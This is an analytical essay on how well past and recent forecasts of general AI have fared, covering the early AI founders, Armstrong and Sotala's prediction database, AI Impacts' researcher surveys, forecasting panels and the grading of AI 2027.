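The Good Judgment data don't resolve this worry, because even the longer questions had to close while the tournament was running. Friedman and colleagues found that precision helped on those questions as well as the shorter ones, but this doesn't show how fast accuracy declines over ten or twenty years.

A short-term record should therefore count for more when a long forecast depends on things the forecaster has already predicted well. Someone who has forecast several years of software results accurately deserves attention when she forecasts next year's. But if her date for general AI depends mostly on whether software skill leads to every other skill, her record is weak evidence that she is right about that step.

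### Why a view without numbers has no score

Both scoring rules need a probability for what happened, and "far off but coming" doesn't give one. Someone who said it in 2016 might have given a 99.9% chance that general AI wouldn't arrive by the end of 2026, or a 70% chance. If it hasn't arrived by then, the logarithmic scores would be −0.001 and −0.36, and we can't tell from the phrase which score the person should get.

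Other people can supply the numbers missing from an informal forecast, but they are then scoring their own reading of the speaker's words. They should publish the numbers before the outcome is known, if possible give the speaker a chance to correct them, and check whether a different reading would change the score.

The White House sentence is specific enough for this to work. If there is no general AI by the end of 2026, the strict reading will score −0.02 and the loose one −0.05, and each will lead the bold forecast by about 2 to 1. If general AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, they will score −5.3 and −3.9, and the bold forecast will lead the strict reading by 20 to 1 and the loose one by 5 to 1.

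## How informal views have fared

Most informal views don't include probabilities, so they can't be graded with a scoring rule. People who grade them have instead checked whether deadlines passed, compared large collections of predicted dates, or looked at the reasons behind the views. The claims of the 1950s and 1960s are the easiest to grade because most of their deadlines are long past.

### Simon and Minsky

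Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI, made many of the early claims that people still quote. Muehlhauser found the original wording of several of them, and of claims by the mathematician I. J. Good.

| Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: in a "visible future" machines will handle the same range of problems as the human mind | None | No grade possible |
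| Simon, 1960: within twenty years machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961: machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime | Minsky died in 2016 | It hadn't happened, but "may" allowed for that |
| Good, 1962: machines will take over the most difficult problems of science in about 1978 | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967: within a generation the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | About 1997, if a generation is 30 years | Missed |

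Muehlhauser doubts that Simon's 1960 claim was about general AI, because Simon also listed work that people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But Simon expected people to keep this work because of comparative advantage, the principle that each party does the work at which it is relatively best. Under that principle, people can keep some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Simon's technical claim was therefore as sweeping as it sounds, and it was wrong. His economic forecast, that people would be only "somewhat less involved" in the daily work of organisations by 1980, was much more modest and much closer to what happened.

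The most extreme quotation from the period is probably unreliable, and a fair grader should leave it out. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the journalist, Brad Darrach, said that Darrach described seeing a robot in action although nobody had demonstrated anything to him. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky later said he had agreed with John McCarthy's estimate of four to 400 years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing it before 1981.

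### Dreyfus and other early sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI researchers' optimism in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", which RAND published in 1965. Programs of the time mostly followed explicit rules and searched through possibilities. Dreyfus argued that people think differently and that early successes with these methods would not lead to general intelligence, but he gave no date for general AI.

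Historians disagree about whether Dreyfus understood the AI of his day. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading Dreyfus's report he judged its criticisms largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". During the 1970s many researchers did give up on general problem solvers and turned to programs with expert knowledge of one narrow subject.

Dreyfus's record also depends on how literally one reads him. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as other passages show, he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. The narrower claim has held up well, but the literal one has fared badly because today's language models run on digital computers and handle much of the ambiguity that the early programs could not. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later included his criticism among five case studies of famous AI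 predictions and concluded from them that experts are generally overconfident.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was a sceptic inside the field. He wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In the same article he said that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells within "the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Those two decades ended in 1983, and the present wave of progress with neural networks began around 2010. In a 1961 panel discussion, Shannon had also suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new kind of computer. His description of it, as groups of components that together perform functions no single component performs, fits neural networks fairly well.

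### Was the field always over-hyped?

Simon and Minsky were atypical even in their own time. In 1961, after Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

The 1972 survey of computer scientists is a better guide to ordinary opinion than the famous quotations. No human-level system existed by 2022, so the 27% who expected one within 20 years and the 32% who expected one in 20 to 50 years were wrong. The 42% who thought it would take longer have been right so far. The experts as a whole were too optimistic, but by much less than the quotations suggest.

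Muehlhauser concluded that hype about general AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts spoke of it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. A second boom came in the early 1980s, but it was mainly about expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to narrow business problems. One of them, R1, configured computer orders and saved its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Only three individual predictions of human-level AI in the collection Muehlhauser examined date from 1971 to 1992. All three were based on extrapolating computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

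Most of the famous failed forecasts came from a small group over about seventeen years. This weakens the argument that nobody should believe researchers now because they have been promising general AI for seventy years. Muehlhauser thought he might have believed that group if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject, but that with more than 40 hours he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce.

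### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

A larger collection of predictions avoids relying on a few famous forecasters. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Of its 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

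Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year by these rules:

- If the predictor gave a 50% date, he used it.
- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the entry summarised a group of experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If the predictor dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

Anyone converting a phrase such as "within thirty years" into a date had to judge whether the speaker meant a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that under Armstrong's rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could become dates 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

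The dates often differed by fifty years, and seven were later than 2100. Armstrong and Sotala saw this as strong evidence that experts predict general AI badly. They had expected poor predictions because research on expertise shows that experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback.

They also tested two popular explanations for poor predictions. The first, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict general AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of it, so they rejected this explanation.

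The second is that general AI always seems to be 15 to 25 years away, soon enough to make the work exciting and late enough to protect the predictor's reputation. They found some support for this. Of 62 predictions they labelled as expert, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 they labelled as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts added nothing, and that newer predictions probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

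The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because only predictions with fairly short deadlines could have failed by 2012. A 1990 prediction that general AI was a century away, for example, could not yet have been proved wrong. Fifteen cases selected this way are weak evidence about the rest. About half of the 95 predicted dates were 2030 or later, so most of the collection still cannot be marked right or wrong.

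### AI Impacts' corrections

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake, as Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The "expert authority" column in the public database recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, but Armstrong and Sotala seem to have read it as recording whether that person was an expert. The database didn't include that information. Both accepted the correction.

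According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, five people, including I. J. Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both the "expert" and the "non-expert" group. The non-experts also included Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, and the experts included Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotations Minsky disowned.

Armstrong then repeated the analysis with people sorted by what they did. "AGI researchers" here are those who were working specifically on general AI.

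| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Predictions differ a lot between groups, although some groups contain very few people. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found the same pattern in predictions made since 2000, with a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside both AI and futurism. Either the people working on general AI knew something the others didn't, or optimists were more likely to choose that work.

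The cluster around 20 years survived the correction, except among the "others". But AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds only weak evidence that forecasters habitually place AI 20 years away, and little sign that a bias causes the pattern. It considers two other biases more plausible. People who become experts in AI tend to be optimists, which it suggests might bring median dates forward by around two decades. People who expect AI early are also keener to publish their forecasts, which might account for up to another decade. Consistent with this, surveys, which also reach people with no striking forecast to publish, gave dates roughly ten years later than public statements by similar groups.

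In a footnote to the White House's 2016 document, the National Science and Technology Council repeated an exaggerated version of the 20-year finding, writing that most of the 95 forecasts had predicted general AI "in the next 20 years". Armstrong and Sotala had found that only about a third of forecasts placed it between 16 and 25 years ahead. In AI Impacts' cleaned version of the data, which has 65 predictions, the median prediction was 30 years ahead.

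### Four views from 2015 and 2016

Several prominent people and institutions gave qualitative views around the time the committee forecast that general AI was "at least decades" away.

When OpenAI (2015) announced its foundation on 11 December, it described existing AI systems as "impressive but narrow". It expected researchers to "keep whittling away at their constraints" and thought that in the extreme case AI would match people at virtually every intellectual task. It said it was hard to predict when this might happen because the history of AI was so surprising.

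Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave an interview the same year for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said such AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, and he didn't know how to do anything useful about it now.

In September 2016, a month before the White House document, 17 specialists published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). They found no reason to worry that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and thought machines with self-sustaining long-term goals were unlikely in the near future.

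| View | Has held so far | Overtaken | Cannot yet be decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | No general AI in the first ten years | The need for a separate method for each application | Whether general AI arrives before October 2036 |
| OpenAI | AI's limits have kept shrinking, and the date is still hard to predict | "Narrow" as a description of the best systems | Whether AI will match people at virtually every intellectual task |
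| Ng | People still learn language from far less text than machines do | The claim that nobody could usefully work on the problem | Whether the wait is hundreds of years |
| Stanford | No AI catastrophe in the years just after the report | Nothing clearly | Whether today's AI agents have long-term goals of their own |

The reasons behind the White House's forecast have held up less well than the forecast itself. The committee saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI partly because each application seemed to need its own methods. Researchers it asked named three kinds of milestone that might show general AI was approaching. The first was success at broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot doing the full range of routine housework as well as a person. The second was a single method that could handle applications that had previously needed several methods. The third was transfer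 learning, in which a system trained to translate English into Spanish, for example, could use that knowledge to learn to write poetry in Russian much faster.

Language models have passed the second and third milestones. A single model can translate, write software and compose poems, using much of the same training for all three. No robot yet does housework as well as a person. The committee recommended that the government monitor such milestones and update the list as expert opinion changed. Following that advice would have given anyone good reason to reconsider the forecast long before 2036.

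The consensus behind the forecast was also less solid than the committee implied. In the same document, the committee cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. That fits "decades away", but 2040 was 24 years off, and someone who gives even odds by then would normally give a substantial chance by 2036. The survey doesn't directly refute the consensus, because the committee attributed it to private-sector experts.

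Ng's comparison is harder to grade because the event changed as people repeated it. In the interview, the event was AI turning evil. Fortune (2016) quotes him making the same comparison about "killer robots" in March 2016. The Future of Life Institute, reporting on a symposium in December 2015, names general AI as the event and adds that Ng by then preferred to talk about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri.

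If he meant that general AI was hundreds of years away, the eleven years since then are only weak evidence for his view. Suppose one person forecast a median wait of 300 years and another forecast 30, and each assumed that the chance of arrival was constant from year to year. The first forecast gives a 97.5% probability of eleven years without general AI and the second gives 77.6%, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.26 to 1.

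Ng's reasons can be tested sooner. He argued that human-level AI needed "significantly different algorithms" because translation programs had been trained on far more English and Chinese text than any person could read, yet still translated much worse. Machine translation has improved enormously since then, so its quality no longer supports his argument as it did, but the programs still need far more text than people do, which does support it. Ng could claim to have been right whether or not the transformer, introduced in 2017, counts as a significantly different algorithm, which is a matter of judgment.

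His practical conclusion, that nobody could usefully work on the problem, has held up less well. AI companies now employ teams of researchers on it. OpenAI's founders were as unsure about the date as he was, but they concluded that the world needed a leading research institution ready for when human-level AI came within reach.

The Stanford panel's claim about long-term goals is hard to grade because both its time frame and its wording are vague. "The near future" could have ended in 2018 or could last until 2030, the year in the report's title. AI agents can now pursue a task for hours, but people usually set the task, so the agents might not count as "self-sustaining", the term the panel used.

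### Recent claims by company heads

The heads of AI companies often give short deadlines, so their predictions can be checked soon. jessicata, who publishes an annual review of AI predictions on LessWrong, graded eleven predictions about 2025. Eight overestimated AI, one underestimated it, one was correct and one was partly correct.

In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata graded this mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to be sure. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would come the next year "for sure". This is a much better claim to grade because it has a definition and a firm deadline, the end of 2026. A single mental task at which the best person still beats every AI system on that date would refute it.

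Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in the spring of 2025 that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". jessicata marked this false by September 2025 "in the relevant sense", and readers then argued about what that meant. Amodei might have meant all lines of code, but that would include millions of useless lines generated by a script. He might also have meant code that large companies put into their products, code at Anthropic, or code with economic value. One reader thought he was probably wrong but that the share could still be quite high.

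Anthropic's larger claim is that "powerful AI", matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. A reader of the review pointed out that this sounds like a promise of Nobel-level discoveries. Such discoveries take years, while Anthropic describes systems that can reason through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. If no AI system has made a Nobel-level discovery by the spring of 2027, critics may say the forecast was wrong, and Anthropic can reasonably dispute that.

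Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, is kinder to company leaders. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well. Most other people, including Todd, expected slower progress than occurred. This is one writer's impression, but he includes his own wrong forecasts as well as other people's. He also reports that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what most forecasters expected.

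### Recent claims by sceptics

Gary Marcus has a mixed record. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would complete more than four of the difficult tasks listed in a bet, and jessicata marked him correct. One task was to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. One reader thought Claude Opus 4.5 could already do this, but Marcus's prediction would still have been correct.

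Marcus did much worse on mathematics. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent progress in mathematics, and Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 AI appeared to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. By October, OpenAI was claiming solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Mathematicians may take years to confirm the prize solution, and some of the other proofs may contain errors. Even if many of them fail, Marcus was wrong to dismiss the forecast as fantasy.

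Aidan McLau, by contrast, was too optimistic about the same event. He gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and none did. If the 2026 proof holds, his date was off by less than a year, though the proof came from a later system than the o-series.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. Many people took this as scepticism because company leaders were talking about two or three years. But October 2035 is still a year before the earliest date consistent with the White House committee's statement. A view considered bold in 2016 was now considered cautious, and nobody will be able to judge its accuracy for years.

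Rodney Brooks, who helped write the Stanford report, has made his scepticism much easier to check. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robots and space travel, which he reviews every New Year's Day and intends to keep reviewing until 2050. He gives some events a year by which they will happen and others a year before which they won't. He marks the most distant "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

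Brooks would be plainly wrong if such a robot went on sale in 2035, whereas a sceptic who says only that such robots are far off can't be proved wrong. But Brooks's list gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell his near-certainties from his hunches, and he grades it himself.

### Errors in grading

The choice of claims can decide the result before grading starts. jessicata found that people mostly expected too much of AI in 2025, while Todd found that almost everyone expected too little over an overlapping period. They looked at different people. jessicata collected striking public predictions and warned that those who make them tend to be enthusiasts. Todd relied heavily on a panel whose members all had to answer the same questions, including those who expected nothing dramatic. A critic who quotes only Musk, or a supporter who quotes only Marcus on mathematics, has determined the result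 by choosing that example. A grader should decide which people and dates to include before looking at the outcomes.

Graders also give credit for vague claims. Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later said this had happened in 2023, when large language models arrived. They were certainly the next big thing, and the timing was good, but they are a form of deep learning, so a strict grader would not have counted the prediction as correct. Where possible, someone other than the forecaster should do the grading and ask what result would have counted as a miss.

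The third common error is to change the definition once the result is in. Some early AI researchers believed that a machine that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue won largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and few people thought it was generally intelligent. The White House committee noticed that people generally think a problem requires AI until someone solves it, and then call the solution routine data processing.

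A forecast should be judged by the test it named, even if researchers later learn that the test measures the wrong thing. Chess taught researchers something about intelligence, and they were right to look for better tests. But Simon's forecast was about chess, so it came true thirty years late. The same rule applies to supporters of AI. If Amodei meant useful code, counting all lines of code later can't make his prediction correct.

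## How explicit forecasts have fared

An explicit forecast comes with a test set in advance, so graders have less to argue about. But most explicit dates for general AI are still in the future, so graders have worked with smaller predictions about single tasks, test scores, company revenue and jobs.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed published researchers four times, asking when HLMI will have a 50% chance of being feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the first three dates in the table, and Portfolio gives the fourth. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

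| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

No one knows yet which date is closest to correct. The first two dates agree so closely that in 2022 they could have been mistaken for settled knowledge, but the forecast date then moved 18 years earlier in about two and a half years. Whatever the correct date is, the researchers of 2022 did not know it to within a decade.

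Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less than their forecast for HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023. On average, the expected dates for these tasks moved one year earlier, though 11 of the 32 moved later, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and may have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their estimates for tasks like folding laundry or proving theorems.

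The dates also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it at 34. The published date of 2047 weights the two groups equally because nobody knows which form of the question produces better forecasts.

Most researchers invited to take these surveys don't answer. In December 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay for the magazine Asterisk, gives rates of 21% for 2016 and 17% for 2022. Nonresponse could bias the forecasts in either direction. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 survey probably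 under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it used to find people to invite. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are too late.

The 2023 survey's forecast of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 can soon be checked, but if HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, that will be only weak evidence against the forecast. Someone who gave HLMI a 1% chance will have put 99% on that outcome, compared with the survey's 90%, a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

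### The 32 milestones of 2016

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school history essay or winning the World Series of Poker. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the answers six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the year a lab might need, he used what the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years.

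The researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then. Levermore judged that AI had done ten, though he thought the true number could be from 7 to 15. The researchers' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. He compared this score with those of several altered versions of the forecasts, and the table adds two constant forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' medians | 0.19 |
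| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 |
| The same 28% for every task | 0.22 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| The same 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer or shorter | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| The researchers' forecasts shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

The researchers got the overall pace about right, since stretching or shrinking all their predicted waits makes the score worse. They were less accurate about which tasks would come first. Giving every task the same 28% chance, based only on their expected total of nine tasks out of 32, would have scored 0.22. Their separate estimates for each task improved on that score by about 0.03. Comparison with the shuffled forecast makes their knowledge of individual tasks look more impressive, but only because the shuffled forecast puts high probabilities on the wrong tasks.

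One more completed task on Levermore's list could have removed most of that advantage. Marking a task as done instead of not done, when the researchers had given it a 10% chance, would have raised their score by (0.81 − 0.01)/32 = 0.025. On the other hand, he rounded their probabilities down where the survey gave no figure for the exact date, which he thought made their score perhaps 5% to 10% worse than they deserved. He also counted only what labs had made public, and warned that he had written the analysis quickly.

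AI had come on faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

### The same questions in 2022

Alexander graded the same 32 milestones and was at first even more impressed than Levermore. By his count, the dates by which the researchers gave a 50% chance of success were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one result fell outside the range they had been 90% sure of. They expected AI to have beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, and it hadn't.

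He changed his mind when he looked at the 2022 survey, which put the same questions to researchers who had published at the same two conferences.

| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | When it happened, by Alexander's grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
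| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–2022 | 2027 | Not yet |

Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 group expected, and none came on time or late. The group had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming that soon. Some had happened before the survey began. The poker program Pluribus beat a World Series champion in 2019, but the group still put that milestone five years away.

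Questions about things that have already happened could easily confuse people, and AI Impacts kept them only so that the two surveys would match. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and according to Alexander's judges it met five milestones that no system had met before. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks they thought would come soonest and the tasks that did.

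He suspects that many respondents choose a wait that sounds suitable, perhaps three years for something easy and six for something harder, and would choose the same wait in any year. Someone who always says "six years" would be right in 2016 about an event that happens in 2022, but would still say "six years" in 2022 when the event is three months away. Over the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to the same date, and would have moved six years if they had kept to the same wait, so the result is halfway between the two.

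On this account the good result of 2016 was largely luck, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks because one product met five milestones at once. A single surprise about language models could explain most of the 2022 group's failure, and only 6% of that group had also answered in 2016. The 2016 group deserves less credit for the same reason, since language models account for several of its successes too. Each survey is therefore closer to a test of one or two broad guesses than of 32 separate ones.

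### An unsolved mathematics problem

The largest error in the series is the forecast for when AI will solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In December 2024 the researchers' median date was about 2054, Todd reports. A year earlier, the survey estimate was 27 years away, or about 2050. The date for this task moved later, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by five years.

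By the end of 2024, the two dates also contradicted each other, so no one could consistently rely on both. The researchers expected HLMI, which covers every task, by 2042, twelve years before they expected machines to solve one famous problem. Few respondents can have noticed, because each saw only some of the questions.

AI may have reached the milestone less than two years after the survey. Three sets of results are relevant, and outsiders have checked some more thoroughly than others.

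- The Millennium problem that OpenAI claimed to have solved in September 2026 is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. In October the solution still lacked formal validation, according to Todd.
- The survey's question covered long-standing unsolved problems in general, so one of the hundreds of other solutions that OpenAI claimed by October could be enough even if the prize claim failed.
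- In November thezvi, in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

A Lean proof requires less trust than an ordinary manuscript, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. The newsletter presents the matter as settled, but its report is weaker evidence than a review by specialists. If any of these results holds up, something the researchers expected to take about 29 years took less than two.

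Todd did little better. He had given the event a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, a forecast that would get a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

The survey's dates for mathematics had never been stable. Researchers' forecast for when AI would prove theorems fit for a top journal moved from 2066 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2022 survey and roughly 2045 in the 2023 survey. Some of that change may come from differences in how analysts combined the answers.

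### Forecasting panels

People who practise forecasting might do better than people who only know the subject. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple base-rate formula. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 points on the AI questions, so its AI forecasts were useful, but less so than its forecasts on other subjects. AI may be harder to predict, or the site may ask harder questions about it.

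LEAP has asked for forecasts of several measures of AI that have since changed a lot. They include scores on FrontierMath, the set of difficult mathematics problems discussed earlier, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming competitions. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, says his forecasts for both were higher than most.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
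| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

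Every result in the table is above its forecast except the time horizon, which is close to its forecast with more than seven months left. The FrontierMath result calls for some caution because OpenAI had access to most of the problems.

The forecasts of time horizons suggest that one of the errors probably came from expecting progress at its older, slower rate. The Forecasting Research Institute opened that survey on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. To reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the record would have to double about once every seven months, which is the average rate for 2019 to 2025. Anyone who expected the faster rate seen since 2024 to continue would have given a higher number. Before the survey closed, METR published its result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the record had doubled in under three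 weeks. One model can be far above the trend, so this doesn't prove that the faster rate will last.

The same panelists were much more cautious about the following years. Going from a 1.5-hour horizon to an eight-hour one takes 2.4 doublings, or 10 to 17 months at the rates of recent years. Yet the median expert put the 50% date for an eight-hour horizon at 2030, the median superforecaster at 2028 and the public at 2037. A forecaster could defend those dates by expecting progress to slow soon, or by doubting that anyone will be able to measure that progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, gives some support to the second reason, since it reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

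In Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most over the previous 18 months, and specialists did somewhat better. That ranking may already be out of date, since in the spring 2026 survey the superforecasters expected slightly longer time horizons and slightly earlier dates for AGI than the specialists did.

### Todd's scorecard

Todd's review, published in October 2026, covers his own forecasts, LEAP's, the December 2024 survey and *AI 2027*. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. His trend extrapolations to the end of 2026 were too low in three or four cases and on track in about three. He also made five formal forecasts on the LEAP panel. Three results fell within his ranges, and the other two were far higher than he expected.

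He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He had also assumed that small early gains would stay small, but a score rising at a steady exponential rate takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%.

Todd's decision to publish his misses was useful, but five forecasts are too few to show much. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answered five independent questions with ranges that each had an 80% chance of containing the answer would still miss two or more about a quarter of the time. Todd didn't give such ranges, and his questions weren't independent. A single jump in model capabilities raised scores in both mathematics and programming, so two of his misses may amount to one.

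The choice of questions is a bigger problem. People write benchmarks for abilities that AI is just beginning to show, because a test on which every system scores zero is useless. A scorecard of benchmarks and revenue will therefore contain few areas where AI has not improved. A fairer sample would include questions about household robots, learning a new job from a few examples, and other abilities that sceptics named in advance. The 2016 survey did ask about robots and games, and the researchers overestimated progress on both.

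Todd also compared groups that had answered different questions. A company leader's podcast remark that something will happen in six months is a different kind of forecast from a panelist's median and range. Todd's rule is to read "six months" from a company leader as six to eighteen months, but he came up with this rule after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new claims.

### The grading of AI 2027

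*AI 2027* is harder to grade than a survey because it is a story with dates for dozens of developments. Its writers presented it as the most likely path, not as a median forecast. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues, who include some of its writers, compared it with events and concluded that AI was advancing 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a development set one year into the story should take 13 to 17 months.

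That is a small error for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast, and its revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion.

A single figure for the pace of progress doesn't show which predictions came true. The early part of the scenario mostly continues trends that were already visible when it was published. Its best-known predictions come later, when AI takes over AI research, improves itself quickly and surpasses people at everything. A forecaster could get the first eighteen months nearly right by extrapolating existing trends and still be wrong about all the later predictions.

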